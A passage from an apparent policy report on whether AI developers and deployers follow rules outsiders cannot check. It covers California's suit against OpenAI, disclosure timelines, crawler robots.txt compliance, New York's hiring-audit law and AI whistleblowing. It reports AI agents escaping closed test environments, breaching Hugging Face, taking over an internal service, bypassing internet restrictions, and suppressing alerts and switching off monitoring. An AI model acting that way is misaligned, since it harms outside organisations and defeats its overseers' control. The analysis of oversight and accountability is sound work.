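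The suit relies on two laws that are older and more general than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the danger to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

He is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by both, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every five minutes. If it instead counted each of the roughly 700 agents that allegedly took part in the Hugging Face attack, the penalty would be $3.5 million.

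The other requests could cost OpenAI far more. Bonta wants the company to give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct. The suit would also force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A judge could then enforce safeguards that OpenAI has until now largely designed and checked itself.

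The claim about misleading statements relies on OpenAI's assurances about monitoring, which Bonta can now compare with what the company did. The nuisance claim does not depend on any promise, so a developer could not avoid this kind of lawsuit simply by saying less about safety.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the company's published reports and strengthened safeguards, and said it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. Other developers' incidents make it less likely that OpenAI was unusually careless, but they do not address the claim that it misdescribed its precautions.

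The case has progressed little since. On 22 November, Bonta repeated in his weekly newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", Reuters reported in *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### How long outsiders waited to find out

Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It had disclosed a fourth hacking incident by 9 September, according to Reuters' report *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). At OpenAI, an agent got past internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after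 agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

In the table, a dash means that the date is unclear.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the company knew | When those affected learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents reach the internet from closed environments | From 26 May | Late May (one team) | — | 26 August |
| OpenAI: agents take over an internal software service | 26 June to 4 July | 27 June (on-call staff); 5 July (full extent) | 6 July (JFrog, about the flaw) | 26 August |
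| OpenAI: breach of Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face found it); 20 July (OpenAI's role) | 16 July (the breach); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI: access to non-public data on Australian government websites (alleged) | June | — | — | By 16 November |
| OpenAI: agent gets past internet restrictions in training | 20 September | By 25 September | — | By 25 September |
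| Anthropic: breaches of three organisations | From April | By 30 July | — | 30 July |

NPR reports, without giving dates, that Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. NPR mentions no such incident at Google, so Pusateri's "every major AI lab" covers more companies than NPR's account does.

OpenAI was quickest to disclose what would have been hardest to keep secret. It announced its role in the Hugging Face breach a day after discovering it. By then, Hugging Face had published news of the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their records, so they would probably have identified OpenAI soon anyway. The public waited about three months to learn what a team had seen in late May, and two months to learn about the decision of 27 June. OpenAI staff had, however, already said at the Black Hat security conference that the activity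 began in May.

A company can delay disclosure without trying to conceal what happened. Companies often keep a software flaw secret until its maker has fixed it, because an early announcement would help other attackers. OpenAI also needed time to reconstruct what hundreds of agents had done. Anthropic disclosed its incidents more than three months after the earliest one, but the disclosure was prompt if the company discovered them only in July.

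The law may not have required some of these disclosures. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the European Union's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype OpenAI never meant to release. California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. An AI company could therefore have a serious incident with an unreleased model without either law clearly requiring it to tell anyone.

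### Earlier cases

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The two companies' joint safety board was supposed to approve such releases but had not reviewed the tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, revealed this in Kevin Roose's New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024). Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had.

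The requirement to go through the board was internal and carried no outside penalty, so it was a fair test of whether a company would follow such a rule in private. On this occasion the company did not, and the public found out about a year and a half later only because a former employee spoke.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team for this work but dissolved it in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team never came close to receiving that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

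OpenAI could have argued that it still had three years to keep the promise, because it had never said how much the team would receive each year. That vagueness made the pledge almost impossible to check while it was in force. But the sources described a widely reported promise that had little effect on how the company divided a scarce resource, which is what decoupling predicts.

Anthropic's best-known early lapses were much smaller, and the company reported them itself. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it said it had fallen short of the letter of its policy in a few instances. For example, it had finished one set of tests three days late, and in some other tests it might have got slightly better performance from the model with standard techniques. It judged the risk minimal in every case.

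Anthropic had little to fear from staying silent about a test that was three days late, because no outsider could have discovered the delay. Its admission suggests that someone at the company was checking work outsiders couldn't see against the policy and took small departures seriously. But admitting trivial faults does a company little harm and can even improve its reputation. The admission is therefore better evidence that Anthropic tracked its compliance than that it would have admitted something serious.

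### Negligence or disregard?

A company can break a safety norm because it fails to notice a problem, or because it notices and carries on anyway. A careless company may still accept the norm, and may improve with better procedures. New procedures will help much less if managers know what the norm requires and set it aside when it is inconvenient.

OpenAI's handling of the May sighting looks more like negligence. One team had information that the people who needed it lacked, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone at the top decided to take the risk. The decision on 27 June is harder to excuse, because the responders knew that agents were moving around the network in ways nobody had intended. The restart on 7 July falls between the two. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, but it waited only two days after finding that it had lost control of part of its research systems.

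OpenAI's decision about where to run its monitors reflected its priorities. It knew the tests used its models' full hacking ability with the usual protections off, but it put its monitoring elsewhere. Bonta blames a culture that valued growth over safety. The New York Times report that executives had dismissed safety warnings months earlier would support him if accurate. OpenAI's account that teams failed to share what they knew supports the more innocent explanation.

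There is also evidence that OpenAI took safety seriously in private. It was monitoring most of its internal coding work before July, even though no outsider could check. It told JFrog about the software flaw within a day of finding the damage, ten days before Hugging Face's announcement. After the breach, it let outside organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate its models' behaviour and publish their own report. In its August report, it disclosed the May sighting and the June decision, which outsiders would have struggled to discover without a subpoena or a leak.

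The pauses were more disruptive. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all work on the model mainly responsible for the breach. It then paused one stage of training for the models it planned to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. That run resumed on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A further pause, announced on 25 September, ended on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's report on the complaint. Days later, Bonta says, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

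All of these pauses came after the breach was public. In June, when only its own staff knew about the problem, OpenAI let the test run. We would expect this pattern if the company behaved better when people were watching. But the problem had also become much more serious. In June the agents had caused trouble inside OpenAI's research systems, and by late July the company knew they had broken into another business. A developer that cared only about the danger might have done the same.

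OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests on 19 July, before it had linked them to Hugging Face, which is slight evidence against the idea that it acted only because of publicity. But by then the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters, so it was protecting itself as well as the public. Chemical companies under their industry's pledge similarly improved most on accidents that would have damaged their own plants.

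Internal messages from 27 June could help distinguish between these explanations. If the on-call staff had no rule telling them when to stop a test, OpenAI was mainly careless. If they knew of such a rule and kept the test running to meet a deadline, they disregarded it. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The lawsuit may also give his office the power to obtain the messages.

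## Do AI deployers and web crawlers follow rules that are seldom enforced?

Many AI deployers and web crawlers follow rules that are seldom enforced, but mostly those that have made their compliance easy to check. When researchers asked nearly all web crawlers to stay off a university website, 11 of the 18 crawlers whose operators had promised to respect such requests complied more than 90% of the time. None of the ten crawlers without a known promise complied more than 38% of the time. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, but a search of 391 employers found only 18 audits, and nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law.

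Leaks and lawsuits mostly reveal failures to comply, but these researchers counted compliance too. The rules they studied apply to companies that use AI or collect data for it, not to the safety work of AI developers.

### New York's hiring law

Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. Each year, an employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor to compare the tool's results for people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no limit on how biased the tool can be, although other discrimination laws still apply.

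Fines range from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, so one violation that lasted a year could cost as much as $547,500. That is a serious sum for many employers, but few have had reason to expect to pay it, because the city has relied mainly on complaints and researchers who studied the law's first months knew of no complaints. If the chance of paying the full amount were one in a thousand, the expected cost would be about $550, probably less than the price of an audit.

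For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for the required audits and notices to candidates as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The students and researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices among the 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

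The true publication rate could be higher or lower than the measured rate. The researchers included some employers they already knew had posted audits, which would raise the measured rate. But they found two of the 18 audits only after writing to employers, so the students probably missed others. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

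### Why a missing audit may be lawful

The law covers a tool only if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and in practice the employer decides whether its own use qualifies. Under the city's rules, a tool counts if the employer relies only on its score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software when only one is required to have it audited.

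Suppose software ranks 300 applications for a recruiter. If she reads them all and treats the ranking as a minor factor, the law does not apply. If she opens only the top 30, the law probably applies, regardless of her company's policy on human judgement. Outsiders can't see how many applications she opened.

Wright and colleagues call the result null compliance, meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the others are breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use a covered tool, or might have posted its audit somewhere hard to find. It might also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding a result it dislikes. The 14 audits would mean 70% compliance if 20 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used a covered tool, but only 7% if 200 did.

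Even these percentages are based on the assumption that every employer with an audit was legally required to have one. But one employer that posted an audit argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. If this is true, the law changed how that employer hired, which matters more than a new web page. The only evidence, however, is the employer's own account.

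### Audits that employers kept to themselves

Some employers seem to have known that the law covered them and obeyed only part of it. In a companion study that Wright and colleagues cite, several audit firms told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. This is the reverse of decoupling, because the employers did the expensive work but skipped the cheap step that would have made their compliance public.

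They had a reason to do so, because a bad result could help someone sue them. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a group's selection rate is suspicious if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 70%, which a rejected woman could use as evidence in a lawsuit.

Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the 80% rule. The most likely explanation is that employers publish good results and withhold bad ones, though the published audits cannot prove it. One employer had already taken down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

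Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case can cost an employer much more than the city's fines. Their example, a federal settlement of $365,000, is less than a year of maximum fines. But an employer that expects no fine from the city would have good reason to fear a lawsuit more.

Here, the law required employers to publish results that could be used against them and offered no protection in return, so fear of later exposure gave them a reason to withhold the evidence.

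### What the city missed

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among other things, the staff doubted the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and the data behind the results.

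No one has confirmed the 17 violations, and several could involve the same company. The city checked 32 companies that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified as having published audits, so the sample was not random and consisted of employers that had at least tried to comply publicly. An employer with a flawed audit may have been less likely to be caught if it had published nothing.

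The department was also unlikely to hear about employers that posted nothing. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, describe one caller who was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Candidates often don't know that software has scored them, so they have little reason to call. The department had done little to look for violations when it told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread ones.

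Wright and colleagues had blamed part of the problem on the law, which they thought did not let the department investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the department could investigate without one but rarely did.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, check whether employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. It would not commit to looking for violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigating the 17 that the Comptroller's staff had found. Timko and Schmidt expect more structured enforcement as a result, though they write for a consultancy that sells these audits.

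The city has since become more aggressive about enforcement. The department has a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, whose early priorities include algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Local Law 144 gives job seekers no right to sue, but in October 2026 the mayor proposed a law that would let workers and other individuals sue over a wide range of unlawful business practices, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026).

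More staff and more lawsuits would increase an employer's risk of being caught, but someone would have to repeat the 2023 search to find out whether more employers now audit their tools.

### A request that crawlers can ignore

Robots.txt is a file in which a website states which automated visitors it doesn't want and which pages they should avoid. It isn't a safety rule, but it is useful here because it only signals a norm. Ignoring it carries no penalty of its own, and anyone with a website's logs can count who complies.

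AI companies have a strong incentive to ignore these requests. Their crawlers, programs that move through websites and copy pages, collect text for training models and find current information for users.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) measured compliance by posting four successive versions of robots.txt on a busy Duke University website, each for two weeks. The first restricted almost nothing. The second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages. The third asked most of them to visit only one section, and the fourth asked most of them to stay away entirely. At the university's request, the last two versions exempted eight crawlers, mostly from search engines.

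The table shows compliance for some well-known crawlers and for Headless Chrome. Many anonymous crawlers use Headless Chrome, a browser that runs without a screen.

| Crawler | Had its operator promised to respect robots.txt? | Waited 30 seconds | Kept to one section | Stayed away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
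| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Headless Chrome | Unknown | 4% | 28% | 1% |

### Did stricter requests work less well?

Average compliance fell from 62% for the delay to 31% for the single section and 26% for the total ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers are less likely to obey stricter requests.

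The averages probably make the total ban look less effective than it was. Kim and colleagues scored each crawler by the share of its requests that went to robots.txt, the only file the ban allowed it to open, and gave more weight to crawlers that made more requests. If one crawler read the file ten times and left, and another ignored it and opened 990 pages, average compliance would be 1%, even though half the crawlers obeyed. They also left out crawlers with fewer than five visits under any version of the file, including any that read the ban once and never came back.

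Many crawlers already waited 30 seconds between pages before anyone asked them to, so high compliance with the delay is weak evidence that the request had an effect. A change in behaviour is better evidence. In Kim and colleagues' tests of individual crawlers, twelve complied significantly more often once the ban was in place, while six did so for the delay. A strict request with no penalty therefore seems to have changed the behaviour of more crawlers than a mild one, even though crawlers as a group obeyed it less.

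Some of the pattern may be technical, because the crawlers may have had trouble interpreting a rule with an exception. Both of OpenAI's crawlers complied poorly when the file let them visit one section, but perfectly when it barred them from the whole site. A company that had decided to ignore the file would be unlikely to obey its strictest version.

### Promises, mistakes and disguises

Crawlers whose operators had promised to respect robots.txt complied much better with the total ban. This doesn't prove that the promises caused the difference, because a company that already intends to respect the file loses nothing by promising to. Kim and colleagues summarise a smaller test from 2024 of seven AI crawlers. The operators of six had promised to respect robots.txt, and all six crawlers did. ByteDance had made no such promise, and its crawler, Bytespider, ignored the file.

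Seven crawlers in the Duke study fell well short of their operators' promises. Yandex's low score may reflect an exemption for its main crawler. Two others were Microsoft link-preview tools that never opened robots.txt. Their designers may have thought that fetching a preview at someone's request is not crawling. Applebot's behavior is harder to excuse, since only 4% of its requests were for the one file it was still allowed to open.

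Crawlers often didn't read the file. In each of the two strictest trials, 15 of 47 crawlers never opened it. On other Duke websites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once a week, although Google's standard is once a day. A crawler that never reads the file may break the rule without its operator having decided to, much as an employer may break Local Law 144 without having heard of it. But reading the file is easy, so an operator that doesn't bother has decided that what it says isn't important.

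Some apparent violations may also come from impostors, because a crawler's operator can choose any name for it. Kim and colleagues found signs of this for 18 crawlers. For example, 33 of the 9,103 visits under Googlebot's name came from networks that Google does not normally use. Such visits were rare, but the university may have blocked most impostors before they reached the logs.

Known crawlers made 42% of the recorded visits to Duke's websites. The other 58% came from ordinary readers and from programs that gave no recognisable name, and researchers can't fully separate the two using the logs. The study therefore measures compliance best among crawlers that identify themselves, which may also be the most likely to comply.

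### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Customers of Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for websites, complained that the AI search company Perplexity could still read their websites after they had banned its crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them with a firewall. Cloudflare tried to catch a crawler visiting under a false name, and in August 2025 Corral, Singhal and colleagues accused Perplexity of this practice in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*.

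Cloudflare's engineers bought new web addresses that no search engine had listed, banned all crawlers from them and blocked the two that Perplexity openly operates. When they asked Perplexity about the websites, it gave detailed answers about their content. Cloudflare says the information came through a program that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac and switched between networks to avoid blocks. It estimates that the program made 3 to 6 million requests a day across the websites Cloudflare watches, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared crawler. If so, 11% to 23% of the combined requests were disguised.

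In the same test, OpenAI's ChatGPT read the ban in robots.txt and stopped crawling. When the engineers removed the ban but blocked the page, it stopped again and did not return under another name.

Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the accusation, since it sells tools that block crawlers and recommended them in the same post. Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet* (2025) calls the public fight that followed "full-on combat of words". The unlisted websites are strong evidence that something fetched the pages for Perplexity, because Perplexity could not have found their contents in an older index. The claim about millions of requests a day is weaker, because it depends on Cloudflare's own method of recognising the disguised program, which outsiders can't check, and some of the traffic could belong to another company's automated browser.

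Whether robots.txt covered the visits is also debatable. The engineers asked Perplexity about particular websites, so a defender could argue that it was opening pages for a user, as a browser does, rather than crawling. Kim and colleagues also list Perplexity among the companies that had not promised to respect the file. But neither point explains why Perplexity disguised its visits. If it believed it was entitled to open the pages, it could have done so under its own name, unless it expected the websites to refuse.

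### Does it matter whether outsiders know who is acting?

Companies that named their crawlers had more to lose than operators of anonymous ones, because a website can block Amazonbot by name and a journalist can write about it. The better compliance of named crawlers could therefore come from fear for the company's reputation or from respect for the norm. Anonymous crawling is closer to unobserved conduct, and anonymous crawlers using Headless Chrome almost completely ignored the total ban. But different people may run these crawlers, so the contrast does not show how the named companies behave when they can't be identified.

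Cloudflare's test comes closer to comparing the same company's behavior when watched and unwatched. If its account is right, Perplexity's disguised program accessed pages that its declared crawlers could not. Cloudflare found no such difference for ChatGPT. Two companies in the same business seem to have responded differently to the same request, which carried no penalty. This suggests that companies' own choices matter a great deal when a rule is only a signal.

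Outsiders could identify every employer in the New York sample, but they could not tell which ones used a covered tool. A company's reputation is at risk only if outsiders can connect the company to an act the rule covers.

### Is ambiguity worse than defiance?

In New York, ambiguity about what the law covers probably hurt enforcement more than open defiance did. Most of the employers that replied said the law did not apply to them, and none said they were covered but would ignore it. The city could have fined an employer that openly refused, but to challenge a claim that the law doesn't apply, it has to find out how much weight recruiters give to a score, which requires interviews and internal records. Some of the 23 employers were probably right, so treating them all as violators would be unfair and slow.

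Website owners can deal with a crawler that openly ignores robots.txt more easily than with one that disguises itself. ByteDance made no promise about Bytespider, and an owner who knows that it ignores robots.txt can block it. With a disguised crawler, the owner first has to recognise it.

Neither case shows that ambiguity causes more violations than defiance does, since nobody knows how many New York employers were covered. But ambiguity can make violations impossible to count, so employers that want to comply can't tell whether their competitors do. Wright and colleagues suggest defining a covered tool by what it produces, such as a score or a ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. An inspector could check that by looking at the software.

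California's SB 53 leaves less room for argument about which models it covers, because it uses a threshold of computing operations, which a developer's records should contain. Its duty to report on "substantially modified" models, which mattered in the dispute over Google's Deep Think, is more open to argument and so closer to New York's approach.

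## Can a company's staff make it follow a rule that outsiders cannot check?

Staff can hold a company to a rule that outsiders cannot check, but only if they notice the breach, dare to object and reach someone willing to act. Laws and company policies gave employees of AI companies stronger grounds for objecting in 2026 than before. There is much less evidence that employees trust these laws and policies to protect them, or that their objections change what companies do.

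Employees who should have run a test usually know when it was skipped, even if nobody outside the company can tell. The legal think tank LawAI points out that employees often witness wrongdoing well before the public or the government learns of it. Fear of retaliation can keep them quiet. Even a rule with a tiny fine can give employees a reason to cite when they object, as the French duelling law did for men who wanted to refuse a challenge.

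### From a breach to a correction

Employees can make a company follow a rule that outsiders cannot check only if they know the rule and notice that the company is breaking it. The company also has to accept the matter as their business, and they need protection from punishment if they object. Someone with authority then has to act on the objection.

Any of these steps can fail. An engineer who has never read the safety framework will not recognise a breach of it, and one who sees only part of a project may not realise that a safeguard is missing. If the wording is ambiguous, a manager can reply that the lawyers read it differently. Some employees with a strong case will keep quiet to protect a promotion. Others will notice a problem but not stop it, as when OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue in June 2026. The people with authority may also have the most to lose by using it,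 which is why Anthropic's staff felt pressure to judge that its models lacked dangerous capabilities.

Suppose 20 employees could see a breach. Of these, 80% know the rule, half of those who know it notice the breach, and 30% of those who notice report it. Each employee then has a 12% chance of reporting (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3), and if they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 92%. If managers act on half the breaches they hear about, the company corrects 46% of them. Doubling the number of witnesses would raise this only to about 50%, because managers would still ignore half the breaches reported to them.

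### Factories and ethics teams

Factories that supply large companies often promise to follow labour codes, although their customers seldom see the shop floor. Researchers used audits of 3,276 suppliers in 55 countries to study which internal structures were associated with keeping those promises. Suppliers that strongly rewarded productivity followed the codes less closely. Those with a workers' union or a certified management system followed them more closely, and each made more difference where the other was present.

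The association in the audits may not be causal, since a factory whose owners tolerate a union may treat its workers better anyway. But the result fits the earlier finding that publicity about workplace hazards improved safety only where unions were strong. It may also help explain why certification alone did so little for chemical companies, since an auditor learns more from workers who can speak freely than from paperwork. A union can also press a complaint without revealing who made it.

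Ethics staff at technology companies have had much less support. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study of these workers, describes companies whose policies, practices and outcomes did not match. Ethics workers had little formal authority and relied on personal influence, in workplaces that prioritised products and their performance figures. Those who pushed for change often took high personal risks, which could be especially serious for people from marginalised backgrounds.

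A study of this kind can't show how common the problem is, and ethics teams may have less power than the safety teams at today's leading developers. Still, it identifies a weakness that a written framework does not fix. If a company gives one employee the job of raising objections and another the power to release the product, the first can rely only on persuasion.

### What the law protects

Before SB 53, an employee who objected to a broken safety promise might have had no law to cite. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) noted that a company might not violate any existing law by releasing a model without following its own safety policy. SB 53 lets employees of large developers report such a breach to the authorities. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, they can also report a developer that hides a critical safety incident or makes misleading statements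 about its framework.

SB 53 protects safety staff from retaliation when they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on what the company is doing about each report. Luskin (2025), in *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*, is critical of SB 53 overall but credits it with requiring companies to post employees' rights in the workplace.

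These protections extend only as far as the law does. If a company drops a safeguard that appears only in its voluntary policy, staff who object may have to rely on the company's promise not to retaliate.

According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*, Article 87 of the EU AI Act protects whistleblowers starting in August 2026. The EU Code of Practice includes publishing a whistleblower policy and reminding workers of it every year among its examples of a healthy risk culture. In the US, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would add federal protection.

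### The channels inside companies

In mid-2025, five of the six AI companies targeted by the campaign *Call on AI companies* did not publish their whistleblowing policies. By the following summer, the Future of Life Institute could read full policies from both Anthropic and OpenAI. It scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on 29 features of a good policy, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The table shows some of the scores for the five American companies.

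| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can easily find the policy | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Protects reports of a broken safety framework | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Protects reports to outside AI safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets investigators and anonymous reporters exchange messages | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has a separate channel for complaints about executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
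| Says confidentiality agreements cannot block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks for retaliation after an investigation ends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Measures whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 29 features | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The last two features matter most for the question of hidden conduct, because all nine companies scored zero on both. A zero can mean that the institute found no information, so outsiders don't know how many employees reported a broken safety promise in 2026, what happened to the reports or whether the reporters suffered for it. Nor can they tell whether a company's reporting channel led to 50 fixes or was never used.

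Scores also depend heavily on what the assessor counts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75% for its "speak-up culture" because its framework promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former xAI engineer sued the company in California in June 2026, claiming it had fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about safety and bias in its chatbot. This is only an allegation, but it concerns retaliation, which a written policy cannot rule out.

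### Do employees know and trust the channels?

The best evidence so far comes from interviews. *Call on AI companies* reports that many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A ban on retaliation would do little to prevent such consequences because they are hard to prove.

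The campaigners wanted companies to improve their policies, and people with complaints may have been more willing than others to talk to the campaigners. An anonymous survey of staff at six large developers could provide a better measure. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protection for AI employees, designed it with Coventry University, and it was still collecting answers in June 2026. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

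AIWI has also collected 22 cases of insiders who spoke up at AI and other technology companies. All six who gave their names tried internal channels before going outside the company, and AIWI found some change at the company in every case. That probably overstates how often speaking up works, because AIWI chose its cases from more than 70, and cases with dramatic results are easier to notice. One of the six won two legal cases against Tesla and about £10,000 in compensation, but remains unemployed.

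The other 16 spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Some described conduct that no outsider could have seen. For example, in April 2025 insiders said OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. AIWI did not ask the companies to confirm these accounts. If the OpenAI account is right, staff knew testing had become weaker and could tell the public, but had not been able to prevent it.

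### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI suspected them of leaking secret model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages.

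OpenAI says it fired the researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers say they never shared confidential information and never received a written explanation. Korbak says the company told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders can't tell which side is right. A company can have good reason to protect its designs, and Anthropic also doesn't let its staff share model architectures with METR.

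The law probably does little to help the three. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who says California law protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Bullock thinks it probably shouldn't protect disclosures to those outsiders. But private groups such as METR are often best able to judge whether a technical safeguard has failed, and companies are starting to invite them in. Staff who work with these groups need to know in advance what they may say.

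OpenAI was unclear about which external disclosures its policy protects. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, it chose the answer that its policy fully protects disclosures to external parties, which the question defined to include journalists and civil-society organisations. But it added a note that the policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies.

Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. Employees who don't know which act led to a dismissal will avoid anything similar. In the example with 20 witnesses, if the share willing to report fell from 30% to 15%, corrections would fall from 46% to 35%.

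The three researchers asked OpenAI to admit outside evaluators, as it had promised, and to state clearly how employees may work with them. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. Clear written rules would be better evidence that it did, since staff could rely on them in the next dispute.

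### The employees' letter

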